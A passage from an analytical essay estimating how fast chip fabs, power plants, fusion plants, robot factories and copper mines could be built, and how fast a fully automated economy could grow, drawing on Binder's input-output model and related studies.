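| Micron New York, first plant | 2022 | Laying foundations | 2029 or 2030 |

Intel's Ohio plant was originally due to produce chips in 2025. Asianet Newsable's *Intel’s $28B Ohio Chip Project Hits Construction Milestone After Years Of Delays* explains that Intel slowed the work on purpose to match spending to demand. Most of the delay is therefore weak evidence of how fast anyone could build the plant.

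Micron, an American maker of memory chips, poured the first concrete for its New York factory in July 2026, nearly four years after announcing the project. That was still more than a quarter ahead of the company's schedule, according to *Micron pours first concrete at $100B New York chip fab* (Obando, 2026). At the time, *4년 기다린 마이크론 뉴욕 메가팹…2029년부터 D램 생산* (박, 2026) gave 2029 as the date for the factory's first memory chips. By December, *Albany just ran its first wafers on a new chipmaking tool* (2026) gave 2030.

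### Installing and tuning the machines

A chip plant can take more than a year to start volume production after its building is finished. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said on the *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that a new plant takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to reach full output, with "no shortcuts". He also said the second Arizona plant's building was complete. Six months later workers were still moving machines in, according to 聯合新聞網's *魏哲家：台積電亞利桑那州第二座晶圓廠 2027年第3季量產進度優預期*. Volume production is expected in the third quarter of 2027, at least 15 months after the building was finished. Intel expects to take about two years from the start of tool installation to operation at Fab 62, based on the dates in Tom's Hardware's *Intel installs production tools at Fab 62 in Arizona*.

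A large chip plant has about 2,000 machines, and each needs around 50 connections for supplies such as power, gases and water. Engineers then adjust hundreds of process steps until most of the chips work. A batch takes about three months to go through the whole process, so Wei's one to two years allow only four to eight complete passes, one after another. Engineers can test parts of the process separately in less time, and they can copy settings from a plant that already works, unless the process is new.

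The machines can also be scarce. Only the Dutch company ASML makes extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns, and it sold 48 of them in 2025. If one machine can do about 90,000 exposures a month, a plant that processes 100,000 wafers a month, with 20 exposures per wafer, would need about 22 machines. A year's supply would therefore equip about two such plants. In WVXU's *Slow progress continues at Intel's New Albany semiconductor fab* (2026), an Ohio county commissioner says that chipmaking equipment has to be ordered about two years ahead.

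The memory shortage of 2026 shows how such lead times slow the response to a jump in demand. AI chips use high-bandwidth memory, which takes about three times as much wafer area per gigabyte as ordinary memory, so making more of it left less capacity for computer and phone memory. *Micron commits $250 billion to US chip buildout* (Chen, 2026) reports that Micron raised its American investment plan to more than $250 billion through 2035. However, its New York plant can't ease a shortage before 2029. *Intel installs first large truss at Ohio factory* (UA.News) relays unconfirmed reports that SK Hynix, another memory maker, might lease part of Intel's half-built Ohio site. Leasing a half-built plant could save years of construction.

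Money and urgency do more to increase the number of plants being built than to shorten the time each one takes. TSMC had nearly 20 plant projects under way in October 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC evaluating Texas production, cooperation with Terafab* (2026). An analyst quoted in Focus Taiwan's *Musk's Terafab plan poses no short-term threat to TSMC* (2026) expected Terafab, the huge chip complex that Elon Musk plans in Texas, to take five to ten years.

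### Power stations and the grid

Builders can put up a large solar farm in six to eighteen months, because it consists of thousands of identical parts and crews can work on each row without waiting for the others. Connecting it to the grid takes longer. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that American power projects completed in 2023 typically started operating nearly five years after their developers requested a grid connection.

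An efficient gas plant takes two to three years to build once its turbine is on order. At the end of 2025, the American manufacturer GE Vernova had orders and reservations for a little over 80 gigawatts of gas turbines and planned to make about 20 gigawatts a year, so a new customer faced a queue of about four years. Manufacturers could shorten the queue by expanding, but they hesitate because demand collapsed after a boom around 2000.

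Large transformers have a similar queue. The International Energy Agency (IEA) reported in 2025 that buyers waited up to four years for one, and that average waits had almost doubled since 2021. Workers wind much of the copper by hand, and the windings have to dry under vacuum before the factory fills the tank with oil. This work takes months, so most of a four-year wait is for a place in the factory.

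Nuclear reactors vary most:

| Reactor | First concrete | First power to the grid | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kashiwazaki-Kariwa 6, Japan | November 1992 | January 1996 | 3.2 |
| Fuqing 5, China | May 2015 | November 2020 | 5.6 |
| Barakah 1, United Arab Emirates | July 2012 | August 2020 | 8.1 |
| Vogtle 3, United States | March 2013 | April 2023 | 10.1 |
| Flamanville 3, France | December 2007 | December 2024 | 17.0 |

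The Japanese reactor was the first of its type in the world, so a new design doesn't have to take ten years to build. But its engineers had spent more than a decade on the design, and its builders had been constructing reactors continuously since the 1960s, whereas the French and American builders had started hardly any for decades.

According to the IEA, power lines take 5 to 15 years to plan, permit and build. SunZia, a line of about 890 kilometres from New Mexico to Arizona, took about 17 years to plan and permit, then about two years to build. China built a 3,300-kilometre line from Xinjiang to Anhui in about three years.

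### Record builds and what they leave out

Tesla's car factory in Shanghai went from permits to a finished building in 168 working days, or about eight months. The company agreed the project with the city in July 2018 and delivered the first cars to customers at the end of December 2019, so the full lead time was nearly a year and a half. The city issued permits quickly, and Chinese banks lent the money. Tesla also copied a production line that it had already spent a year debugging in California. Only about 30% of the parts came from China at first, so the factory relied on existing suppliers elsewhere.

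xAI, Musk's AI company, built the first stage of its Colossus data centre in Memphis in 122 days. It held 100,000 AI chips, and xAI doubled that in another 92 days. The company moved into an empty factory and brought in gas turbines on trailers because the local grid couldn't supply enough power. Nvidia was already making the chips in large numbers, and some had been meant for Tesla. The 122 days leave out the construction of the factory, the turbines and the chips.

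Prefabrication can hide even more of the work. In 2015 a Chinese company put up a 57-storey tower in Changsha in 19 working days, but it had first spent four and a half months making the 2,736 modules.

### A slow build and a fast one, part by part

| Part | Vogtle 3 | Colossus, first stage |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Standard design approved in 2011, with details unfinished when construction began | Standard racks in an existing hall |
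| Permits | 3 years 11 months from application to licence | Few before work began; a permit for 15 turbines came a year later |
| Ordered equipment | Ordered from 2008; factory-made modules arrived late and faulty | Chips already in production, turbines rented |
| Site work | 9 years 2 months, up to the first hot tests | About 103 days |
| Commissioning | 2 years 3 months | 19 days from the first rack to the first training run |
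| **Total** | **15 years 4 months** | **122 days** |

A reactor and a data center are very different projects, so management doesn't explain most of the gap in their build times. AI would affect some parts of the build time more than others.

Design time could shrink from years to days, and a better design would probably save even more time later. At Vogtle, workers had to redo a lot because drawings changed or parts didn't fit. Exyte recommends "virtual commissioning", in which engineers test a detailed digital model of a plant before anyone builds it. AI should be very good at this, as long as the model matches the real site. How quickly a government could issue permits depends mostly on the rules.

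With AI planning, companies can order equipment earlier and find substitutes, such as the turbines xAI rented. If everyone wants the same equipment, though, only more factories can shorten the queue, and those also take time to build. New factories could eventually end the four-year waits for turbines and transformers, but casting, machining, winding and drying the parts would still take months.

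Robots could speed up site work a great deal. A large chip plant takes 30 to 40 million hours of construction work. If each robot matches a human worker's pace and never stops, about 8,000 robots could supply 35 million hours in six months. In practice they would get in one another's way, and some tasks would have to wait for others, since pipes can't be installed until the floor is built. Chip plants take 13 months to build in Taiwan and 24 in the United States. That gap is better evidence than this calculation of how much time constant work by an experienced crew can save, though it also reflects other differences.

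Concrete delays construction less than people often suppose. Engineers usually specify its strength at 28 days, but builders can often continue within a few days, and a factory can harden precast pieces overnight with steam. Very thick foundations need weeks to cool because they crack if the inside stays much hotter than the surface. Prefabrication avoids some of this waiting and lets work go on in many places at once. But faults in the prefabricated modules that Vogtle's design relied on were one of the main causes of its delay.

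Commissioning is probably the hardest part to shorten, because it consists of running the actual plant and fixing what goes wrong. Experience also helps here. Vogtle 4 took about 13 months to go from the start of hot tests to commercial operation, less than half as long as its twin, Vogtle 3. Better models might give a first plant some of the benefit that a second plant gets from experience.

A chip plant takes 19 months to build in Taiwan, according to Exyte, and another one to two years to tune, according to Wei, for a total of 31 to 43 months. If AI and robots made design and permits instant, halved construction time, and needed only two to four passes of wafers to tune the process, the total would fall to roughly 13 to 19 months, provided all the machines were ready on time. If these guesses are about right, chip plants would be finished two or three times as fast, a far smaller speed-up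 than the one in thinking.

### Why averages and best cases both mislead

An average over past building projects, like the historical intervals for nuclear power, usually overestimates how long construction has to take, because it includes avoidable delays such as part-time shifts and inexperienced crews. Including Intel's Ohio plant in the average, for example, would count time Intel chose to spend waiting for customers as time needed for construction.

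Average build times can also be too short. VerWey's figures include only plants that had started production by December 2020, so they leave out plants that were cancelled or still unfinished.

Record builds make construction look faster than it usually is, because people choose them for their speed and often start timing them late. They also rely on resources that only a few projects can have, such as an empty factory or a fleet of spare turbines. A record therefore shows how fast a single project can go when the economy has spare capacity, but it is little guide to how fast everything could be built at once.

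A fast but routine build, such as a Taiwanese chip plant or a Japanese reactor of the 1990s, is a more useful starting point. The estimator can then add time for any stages the published figure leaves out, and shorten a stage only where there is a specific reason to.

### A range for the first fusion plant and its successors

Fusion machines have taken from about five years to more than twenty to build. European countries built JET, an experimental machine in England, between 1978 and 1983. Commonwealth Fusion Systems began work on the site for SPARC in 2021 and planned to switch it on in 2027. Construction of ITER started in 2010, and its organisers now expect research to begin in 2034. ITER is much larger than the other two, and its members make the parts in many different countries, so it is a poor guide to how fast a single determined builder could work.

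The range below starts once a design is ready to build and leaves out any wait for permits.

| Part | Short case (years) | Long case (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Final drawings and site preparation | 0.25 | 1 |
| Magnets, vessel and buildings, all made at the same time | 1.5 | 5 |
| Assembly | 0.5 | 2 |
| Commissioning up to steady power | 0.5 | 2 |
| **Total** | **about 3** | **10** |

The short case is slightly faster than Japan's fastest reactor construction and assumes that factories for the magnets already exist. The long case is close to the construction time of Vogtle 3. In either case, commissioning takes at least several months because engineers have to pump out the vessel, cool the magnets close to absolute zero and raise the power in stages.

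If three machines must be built one after another, the range becomes about 8 to 30 years, plus the time needed to learn from the first two. The upper end is pessimistic because the experimental machines could be smaller and quicker to build, and engineers could start each machine before finishing the previous one.

Later plants should take less time, perhaps 1.5 to 5 years each, because the parts would come from production lines and the crews would have experience. Supplying a fifth of today's electricity would require about 800 one-gigawatt plants. The world connected about 30 gigawatts of nuclear reactors to the grid each year at the mid-1980s peak, and at that rate 800 gigawatts would take about 27 years.

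In the fastest case, builders would set up the factories while a few plants went through the three-year trial described earlier, then build the other plants all at once in about two years. If each plant took as much labour as a chip plant, construction alone would occupy about 1.6 million robots working day and night for those two years. Provided there was enough tritium to start all the reactors, wide use would come about 5 years after the first working plant in the best case, or 27 years after it at the old nuclear pace.

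## How fast a fully automated economy could grow

Building 800 fusion plants in two years would take about 1.6 million robots and many new factories. How soon an economy could have them depends on how fast its machines can make more machines. Today the supply of workers limits that pace. A country has little reason to double its factories because it would have nobody to staff the new ones. If robots could do all the physical work and AI all the planning, factories would also produce their own workforce. One year's output could then add to the next year's capacity, and growth would compound at a rate set by the machines.

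### From AI-directed workers to robot factories

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar call this process an industrial explosion in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which Forethought labels a rough research note. They expect three stages. First, AI directs human workers, for example by watching each person through a phone camera and advising them. Then robots replace the workers and build more robots. Finally, very small machines take over production, because small things are generally faster to build than large ones.

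Davidson and Hadshar guess that the first stage could raise physical output about tenfold. They multiply three gains: twofold from making ordinary workers as productive as the best ones, threefold from running every firm as well as the best firms, and twofold from office workers moving into manual jobs. Their estimate is probably too high, because twice as many workers sharing the same machines would make less than twice as much. The first two gains also overlap, since good workers are part of what makes a firm productive.

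The appendix estimates the first robot doublings in two ways. The first uses US manufacturing, which produced about $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with $5.4 trillion of equipment and buildings (the note says billions, evidently by mistake). If all that value were invested in new equipment and buildings, the stock would double in about two years, and running day and night under better management might cut this to one year. The second considers a robot that costs $100,000 and does $240,000 worth of work a year. It would pay for itself in five months, but building new factories for the robots would stretch the doubling time to a year or two, and cheap AI planning would bring it back to about one year. Neither method is precise, and the appendix concludes that the first doublings would take "a few years", compared with six years for the most recent doubling of the world's robots.

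The much faster later figures come from experience curves, which describe how a product gets cheaper as its makers produce more of it. Judging by other industries, Davidson and Hadshar expect the number of robots to double one to five times before the doubling time halves. If each halving takes three doublings and the first doubling takes a year, the economy would reach a doubling time of about six weeks after a little over five years. Growth would become infinite in year six, so something must stop the process before then. Davidson and Hadshar look to animals for a plausible limit. Rats can double their numbers in about six weeks, and fruit flies in days.

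These later figures are far more speculative than the first doublings. Factories have built fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots so far. Davidson and Hadshar calculate that 5% of the sunlight reaching the Earth could power 100 trillion robots, but getting there would take thirty doublings, far more than most industrial records cover. Flies also find their food ready-made, while robot factories would have to mine and refine their materials. The note acknowledges that factories or infrastructure might get cheaper more slowly than robots and slow everything else down.

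### Input-output tables and the maximum rate

The most detailed calculation is in *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) by Damon Binder, a physicist by training who works at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving. Binder uses government input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. The entries for aluminium, for example, include the electricity, ore and machining that go into it. Companion tables list the machines and buildings each industry owns.

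A hypothetical economy makes only steel and machines. Each machine contains half a tonne of steel. One machine in a steel mill produces a tonne of steel a year, and 75 machines in a machine works produce 100 new machines a year. Those 100 machines need 50 tonnes of steel, so 50 more machines must work in the mill. Together, the 125 machines produce 100 new ones a year, or 80% of their own number. If 10% wear out each year, the stock grows at a rate of 70% a year and doubles in about twelve months.

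This is the economy's maximum self-reproduction rate, also called the von Neumann growth rate after the mathematician John von Neumann. The economy achieves it only with 60% of its machines in the works and 40% in the mill. If it started with 25 machines in the works and 100 in the mill, it would make machines at only a third of the full rate, and most of the mill would stand idle. It would have to put its new machines into the works until the balance was right. If people took half of the new machines for their own use, growth would fall to 30% a year, because replacing worn-out machines would still take 10%.

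Binder does the same calculation for 398 American industries, using tables for 2017:

x = Ax + Dx + gKx

Here x lists the output of every industry, A is what each industry uses up, D is what it needs to replace worn-out capital, and K is the machines and buildings it must have. The maximum growth rate is the largest g at which all the industries can supply one another. Binder assumes that robots and AI replace all workers but that production methods otherwise stay the same.

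| Step added to the calculation | Round the clock, with normal stops | Every hour of the week |
|---|---|---|
| Labour is free | 0.85 a year | 1.38 a year |
| Industries pay for robots and computing | 0.79 | 1.26 |
| Mining and energy cost more | 0.70 | 1.20 |
| New equipment and buildings take time to come into use | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| People consume part of the output | 0.32 | 0.57 |

These are continuous growth rates, so an economy growing at 0.59 is 80% larger after a year. With delays included, output doubles in 14 months in the first column and 9 months in the second. After consumption is subtracted, the doubling times are 2.2 and 1.2 years.

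Robots make little difference to the growth rate because they are cheap compared with the value of their work. Binder assumes a body costing $30,000, which would pay for itself in about six weeks if it did $30 worth of work an hour nonstop. If both robots and computing cost ten times as much, the growth rate would fall from 0.79 to 0.46. A tenfold increase may be too small a test for computing, because his central figure comes from an estimate of how much computing matches a human brain, and the plausible range of that estimate spans a factor of 10,000.

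For consumption, he uses a standard economic formula in which people weigh goods now against more goods later:

chosen growth rate = (maximum rate − ρ) / η

The discount rate, ρ, is how much less people value consumption for each year they have to wait for it, and η measures how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as people consume more. Setting ρ to about 0.1 and η to about 1.5 reproduces his figures. Nobody knows whether people would save this way in such an economy. Countries competing for military power might reinvest much more.

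The results are not specific to American industry. With free labour and plants running as they do now, Binder gets rates from 0.39 in Germany to 0.68 in France. This range excludes Ireland and the United Kingdom because their data are unreliable. In the same, less detailed data, the rate for the United States is 0.54.

### What a delay costs

Delays matter because a growing economy has to supply this year's new machines from the smaller output of an earlier year. If new machines in the steel-and-machines economy take T years to come into use, its growth rate solves this equation:

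g + 0.1 = 0.8 × e^(−gT)

The 0.8 is the number of new machines each machine makes in a year, and the 0.1 is the share that wears out. The last column of the table uses 1.6 instead of 0.8.

| Delay | Doubling time | Doubling time if machines are twice as productive |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 months | 5½ months |
| 6 months | 16 months | 9 months |
| 1 year | 20 months | 12 months |
| 2 years | 26 months | 17 months |

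More productive machines speed up growth less when delays are long. Without a delay, doubling the machines' productivity cuts the economy's doubling time by more than half, but with a two-year delay the cut is only about a third.

Binder assumes an average delay of one month for equipment and six months for buildings. The six months correspond to about a year of construction, because materials go into a building gradually and he counts their average wait as half the construction time. This delay is reasonable for an ordinary factory but too short for a chip plant, where nearly all the expensive machines sit in place while engineers spend months tuning them. If buildings took four years instead of one, the growth rate before the allowance for mining and energy would fall from about 0.66 to 0.48.

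### Why the first doubling takes years

Today's economy, like the one with too many machines in the steel mill, doesn't have the mix of industries that would let it grow fastest. Machinery makes up 1.1% of American output, but would make up about 17% in an economy growing at the maximum rate. Binder therefore models the change industry by industry, never letting people's consumption fall below its present level. In his model, machinery and metals double within months. Energy is the slowest of the important industries to grow, because it is already large and needs a lot of equipment, so he uses it as a measure of the whole economy.

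| Case | Energy output doubles after | Quadruples after |
|---|---|---|
| Everything above present consumption reinvested, no delays | 2.4 years | 3.8 years |
| Half of output reinvested, half-year delay | 4.3 years | 6.6 years |
| 30% reinvested, one-year delay | 6.7 years | more than 10 years |

All three cases assume round-the-clock operation. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) summarizes the result as electricity doubling in about four years and again in another two.

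Starting slowly would delay growth less than one might expect. In a simpler version of the model, investors put a fixed share of national income into a separate robot economy, which then reinvests everything it makes. Total output doubles in about five years if that share is 13%, and in about twelve if it is only 0.1%. The gap is this small because compounding makes up for most of the difference in investment.

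These models measure time from the point when machines can already do every job. Superintelligent researchers would first have to design and test the robots needed for this, and investors would need time to change their plans. But the economy may already have moved towards machinery and automation by then.

Laboratories are a small industry, so a society that gave them priority could expand them before the whole economy doubled, and much sooner than it could expand its power supply. This would raise the caps on research speed described earlier, though mostly after the first few years.

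### Doublings in four to eight months

Production methods would also change once labour was cheap. Binder estimates how much faster growth could be with existing or past methods, assuming round-the-clock operation.

| Methods | Growth rate | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Present methods | 0.68 a year | 12 months |
| No offices, driver's cabs or other things for human workers | 0.88 | 9½ months |
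| Also better management, cheaper equipment and more labour-intensive work | 1.28 | 6½ months |
| Older methods for many goods, with fewer human needs, better management and cheaper equipment | 1.69–1.84 | 4½–5 months |

Industry has spent seventy years replacing workers with machines, so older production methods need less equipment and would help a fully automated economy grow faster. A 1947 steel mill used less equipment per tonne than a modern one but needed many more workers, and plentiful robots could do that work. Cheaper, less durable equipment would also help, because durability matters less in a fast-growing economy. If output doubles every year, it grows a billionfold over a machine's thirty-year life, so what the machine produces in its later years hardly matters.

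Binder's central range is a rate of 1 to 2 a year. He is most confident about the gain from removing offices and other things that only people need, and he is cautious about the gain from better management. In American data, a factory at the 90th percentile is about 50% more productive than the average, and he assumes AI could eliminate only about a third of the spread between plants. The resulting gain is much smaller than the threefold gain from better-run firms that Davidson and Hadshar assume.

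The four-to-eight-month range assumes that AI removes all time spent on regulation, that every project matches the fastest demonstrated construction times, and that nobody waits in a queue for equipment. Ignoring queues is reasonable once all industries are growing in step, but less reasonable in the first years, when every builder wants the same turbines and machine tools. The cost of scarcer resources also hasn't been recalculated for these methods. The range is therefore a poor guide to the first doubling, and even later doublings would need good luck to be that fast.

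### How fast robot production grows today

Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, start from existing factories and find that robot production doubles about every three years on average.

| Type | Made in 2025 | Recent doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoid robots | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
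| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |

The humanoid figure is high, but it is based on very few robots, and most buyers want them for research or publicity. A sudden jump in demand could make production of the other types grow faster. In the Second World War, annual growth in American fighter plane production rose from 1.25-fold to 2.8-fold. Denain and Rivière infer from this and similar cases that production of robotic arms, drones and wheeled robots could double every 10 to 16 months.

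Building factories would cause the first delay. A new factory takes six to nine months to build in China when builders hurry and more than two years in most Western countries, although converting a car plant takes only six to ten months. Making ten million humanoid robots a year would require about twenty factories the size of Tesla's in Texas.

Most humanoid robot parts are plentiful, except the precision reducer, a gearbox that turns a motor's fast, weak rotation into slow, strong movement at a joint. A typical humanoid has 20 to 40 reducers. The world makes about three million of the planetary type a year, and a simple humanoid needs six, so present output could supply at most 500,000 robots a year if nobody else bought any, about thirty times current humanoid production. Making reducers doesn't require the extreme precision or clean rooms of chipmaking, and Denain and Rivière think output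 could grow 10- to 30-fold by 2030 if demand soared.

If demand jumped at the end of 2027, they expect manufacturers could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. They assume ordinary people run the factories and robots don't help to build them. Binder's transition model has about 20 million robots at work after four years. If production kept doubling every year, there would be 14 to 29 million by then under the plausible range, but only 4 to 9 million under the lower one. His early robot numbers are therefore optimistic but not absurd.

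### Chips and other gaps in the tables

One reader of Binder's series thought production of the most advanced chips might be the main bottleneck. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the capital a growing economy needs, and that expanding the industry can compensate for its long lead times. He added that he hadn't studied the matter in detail and might have missed a problem hidden inside a larger sector.

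There is good reason to suspect one. His model covers purchases by 398 industries but has capital requirements for only about 70 broader groups, so it uses each group's figure for every industry in it. A chip plant is therefore given the same capital requirement per dollar of output as electronics manufacturing in general, although it needs far more than a plant that assembles radios.

In steady growth this error might not matter much. Suppose chip plants made up 5% of all capital and took two years to become useful. At a growth rate of 0.6 per year, the delay would multiply their share of the capital requirement by 3.3 and raise the total requirement by about 12%, so Binder's answer works in that case. During the first few years, however, the chip industry can only grow from its present size, and a shortage of ASML's lithography machines could hold it back.

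How much this slows the start depends on how much computing a robot worker needs. Binder's central estimate is that one server with eight AI chips replaces about 130 workers. At that rate, replacing 100 million workers would take roughly six million chips, sixty times as many as the first stage of xAI's Colossus. If each replacement needed a hundred times as much computing, at the top of the plausible range, it would take 600 million chips, and chip production could well delay the first doublings by years. In the fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder grants that vehicles, robots and chips might limit growth more than energy does, and that they are harder to analyse from basic physics.

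The tables also describe an economy built mainly to serve consumers, and its methods might not scale to one in which machinery takes sixteen times its present share of output. Wassily Leontief, who developed input-output analysis in the 1930s, used it in 1945 to predict American steel requirements for 1950 to within a couple of percentage points. But the American economy changed far less in those five years than ours would in becoming a robot economy. Binder thinks the old data make his estimate conservative, since producers would adapt their methods. This is likely for offices and driver's cabs, but less clear for specialized equipment that only a handful of firms know how to make.

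### Demand and the limits of growth models

*Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) defines explosive growth as more than 30% a year for the whole world economy. Binder's rates after consumption are equivalent to 38% to 77% a year. *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2023) accepts that AI could bring a dramatic speed-up but describes even sustained 30% growth as hard to imagine.

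One of its objections is that models of explosive growth depend on a knife-edge assumption. If doubling all the machines, including robot workers, doubles output, growth can continue forever. If output rises by slightly less, growth eventually fades. Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?* gives the usual defence that an economy could set up identical copies of everything it already has. Land and rich ores are hard to copy, so the objection has some force over the very long run, but it matters less over the number of doublings that would transform research. If output grew in proportion to capital to the power of 0.95, the growth rate would be only about 30% lower after ten doublings. With a power of 0.9, it would be 50% lower.

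The Foundation for American Innovation also points out that new ideas keep getting harder to find. This is a problem for the ever-faster doublings that Davidson and Hadshar expect, but it doesn't affect Binder's main calculation, which assumes no research at all.

Growth could also stall if nobody bought the output. The Foundation for American Innovation argues that if owners kept spending all their income on more machines, production would outrun consumption and profits would collapse, as with China's empty new towns. Binder replies that giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. That would absorb more than three doublings of output, or most of the first decade on his timetable. But people would also need the money to buy these goods. If robots drove down wages, owners or governments would have to do much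 of the buying.

Some tasks might also be hard to automate. Binder argues that if people still had to do one task in twenty, production could grow twentyfold before it ran short of workers, because everyone else could move to that task. This works if people can learn the remaining jobs and if those jobs are limited by a shortage of workers. Adding workers wouldn't speed up a job that takes five years however many people do it.

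Grilo (2026), in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, accepts that Binder has shown an industrial explosion to be possible, but thinks his analyses give very little evidence of how likely it is. The criticism is fair, because Binder starts from full automation and calculates what the machines could then do. He writes that anyone who predicts slow growth is predicting that full automation won't happen, and he allows that they may be right. But growth could also be slow for other reasons, such as a long shortage of chips or owners who prefer to consume rather than invest. His rates are best used as ceilings for present-day production methods, with a separate judgement about whether and when machines will be able to do all the work.

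## Mining, materials and energy supply

Binder's growth rates depend on mines and power stations expanding along with the factories they supply. To test whether a material would slow growth, we need to know how much of it exists, how many tonnes producers can extract each year, and how much energy and equipment each tonne takes. A material that is plentiful in the ground can still be scarce for a decade because new mines take so long to open.

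### Copper in the ground and copper per year

Copper is a good test because nearly all electrical equipment contains it. Flanagan (2026), in *Copper*, gives the US Geological Survey's figures:

| Measure | Million tonnes |
|---|---|
| Mined in 2025 | 23 |
| Reserves | 980 |
| All identified copper still in the ground (2015 estimate) | 1,500 |
| Undiscovered copper (2015 estimate) | 3,500 |

Copper reserves, the deposits that companies could mine profitably today, would last 43 years at the present rate of mining. Reserves grow when prices rise or explorers find more copper, so it won't run out then.

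Binder puts all the copper ever mined at about 800 million tonnes and notes that nearly all of it is still in use. A second economy the size of today's, built in the same way, would need another 800 million tonnes. Reserves could supply that, but mining it at the present rate would take 35 years. The copper in use can therefore grow by at most:

yearly output ÷ amount in use = 23 ÷ 800 ≈ 3% a year

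Doubling the copper in use within five years would require the stock to grow about 14% a year. That would take 110 million tonnes in the first year, nearly five times what mines produce annually.

An automated economy would need less copper than this if it built machines before houses. In the United States, 42% of copper goes into buildings and 30% into electrical products and industrial machinery. If the copper already in use is divided the same way and only that 30% had to expand, devoting all of today's output to it would let it grow by nearly 10% a year. This is still too slow for Binder's first doublings, so mining would have to expand early.

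Output can grow quickly in a small industry. Lithium demand has risen by about 25% a year over the past two years, according to the IEA's *Global Critical Minerals Outlook 2026* (2026), a rate that doubles demand about every three years. To double their output, copper miners would have to add about a hundred times as many tonnes as lithium miners would.

### From discovery to a working mine

The financial data company S&P Global regularly measures how long mines take to go from discovery to first production. Manalo (2026), in *From Discovery to Delay*, found an average of 14 years for 203 working mines, nearly 30 years for 29 that have yet to open, and 16 years overall. For copper, the IEA gives about 17 years, according to MINING.COM's *Acid test*.

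Manalo adds that the unopened mines are taking five times as long as mines that opened in the 1990s. This comparison is misleading because the study includes only deposits discovered since 1990, so any mine in the sample that opened in the 1990s took at most ten years. An earlier study, Manalo (2024), found a smaller increase, from 12.7 years for mines that opened in 2005–2009 to 17.9 years for those that opened in 2020–2023.

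*Mine development times* (Bonakdarpour, Hoffman and Rajan, 2024) divides the average development time for 34 copper mines into three stages. The last column is a rough judgement of how much time AI and robots could save.

| Stage | Average (years) | Possible saving |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery, exploration and studies, including much of the permitting | 12.4 | Most of the drilling, mapping and engineering time |
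| Wait for a decision to build, mostly for finance and construction permits | 1.4 | The wait for finance, if investors have plenty of money |
| Construction | 2.4 | Perhaps half |
| **Total** | **16.2** | |

These data don't separate the time spent getting permits from the time spent raising money. Manalo (2023) reports that permits take seven to ten years in the United States but about two in Australia and Canada, so much of the American delay comes from its permitting rules. Raising money can also take years. The owners of the Bystrinskoye copper mine in Russia finished their feasibility study in 2011, had trouble financing the project, and opened the mine in 2018.

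A rapid expansion could skip most exploration, because companies already know of many deposits they haven't mined. Prospectors found the Resolution copper deposit in Arizona in 1995, for example, but it may not produce until the mid-2030s. With permits in place, a shallow mine at a known deposit might open after a year of final drilling and design and one or two years of construction. Deep mines take longer. At Oyu Tolgoi in Mongolia, miners began underground production in 2023 and expected to need about five years to reach full output.

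Binder's model probably makes mining expand too quickly at first. He uses a six-month delay for all structures, but his rule of counting half the construction time would give an average copper mine a delay of 1.2 years, even with its permits and design complete.

### Poorer ore and the mineralogical barrier

Miners have generally used the best ore first. Copper ore contained about 2% copper in 1900 and contains about 0.5% today, so producing a tonne of copper now requires digging up and crushing about 200 tonnes of rock. At 0.25%, it would take 400 tonnes. Binder assumes that the equipment needed per tonne of copper rises in proportion to the amount of rock.

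| Size of the economy | Copper mined in all, including the past (million tonnes) | Copper in the poorest ore needed | Mining equipment per tonne of copper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 800 | 0.5% | 1 |
| Twofold | 1,600 | 0.37% | 1.4 times as much |
| Fivefold | 4,000 | 0.25% | 2 times |
| Tenfold | 8,000 | 0.15% | 3.3 times |

The first two totals are Binder's, and the last two extend his rule that copper in use grows with the economy. For the tenfold economy, he says only that the total exceeds 5,000 million tonnes.

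The fivefold estimate is plausible. It would require 3,200 million more tonnes of copper, which is everything identified so far plus about half of what geologists expect to find. Equipment needs might also rise more slowly than Binder assumes. He cites Fizaine and Court's study of 34 metals, which found that the energy needed per tonne rises less than proportionally as ore gets poorer, partly because smelting a tonne of copper takes the same energy whatever ore it came from. If equipment followed the same pattern, an economy five times as large would need only about 1.5 times as much equipment per tonne.

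The tenfold estimate is much weaker, because 7,200 million more tonnes is well above the Geological Survey's total for identified and undiscovered copper. Costs may also rise suddenly. In 1976 the geologist Brian Skinner argued that scarce metals occur in two different forms. In ore, copper forms separate mineral grains, which mills can float off on bubbles after grinding the rock to powder. In ordinary rock, single copper atoms sit inside the crystals of other minerals, and getting them out means breaking down the whole rock chemically. Skinner thought there was little copper in between these two forms.

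This gap is called the mineralogical barrier, and for copper it probably lies at around 0.1%. The energy needed per tonne might rise by a factor of 100 to 1,000 below it. The usual methods stop being practical at about 0.2%, so the 0.15% ore in the last row of the table would need better methods even if Skinner was wrong. Iron and aluminium have no such barrier because they are common in ordinary rock.

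More expensive metal would slow growth only slightly as long as miners stayed above the barrier. Binder estimates that poorer metal ores would lower his growth rate by about 0.02 a year, because steel matters far more than copper and metal mining uses a small share of all equipment.

### Aluminium as a substitute

Manufacturers can replace much of the copper with aluminium. An aluminium wire needs about 1.6 times the cross-section to carry the same current but weighs half as much. Most overhead power lines already use aluminium. Motors and transformers with aluminium windings are about 1.3 times as large and heavy as those with copper windings. Copper would be harder to replace in chips and very compact motors.

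Aluminium ore is abundant, but smelting a tonne of the metal takes about 15 megawatt-hours of electricity. Replacing a year's mined copper would take about 11.5 million tonnes of aluminium and 170 terawatt-hours, around 0.6% of the world's electricity. A long copper shortage would therefore probably make equipment bulkier without stopping growth, though it could cause delays while factories redesigned their products and smelters expanded.

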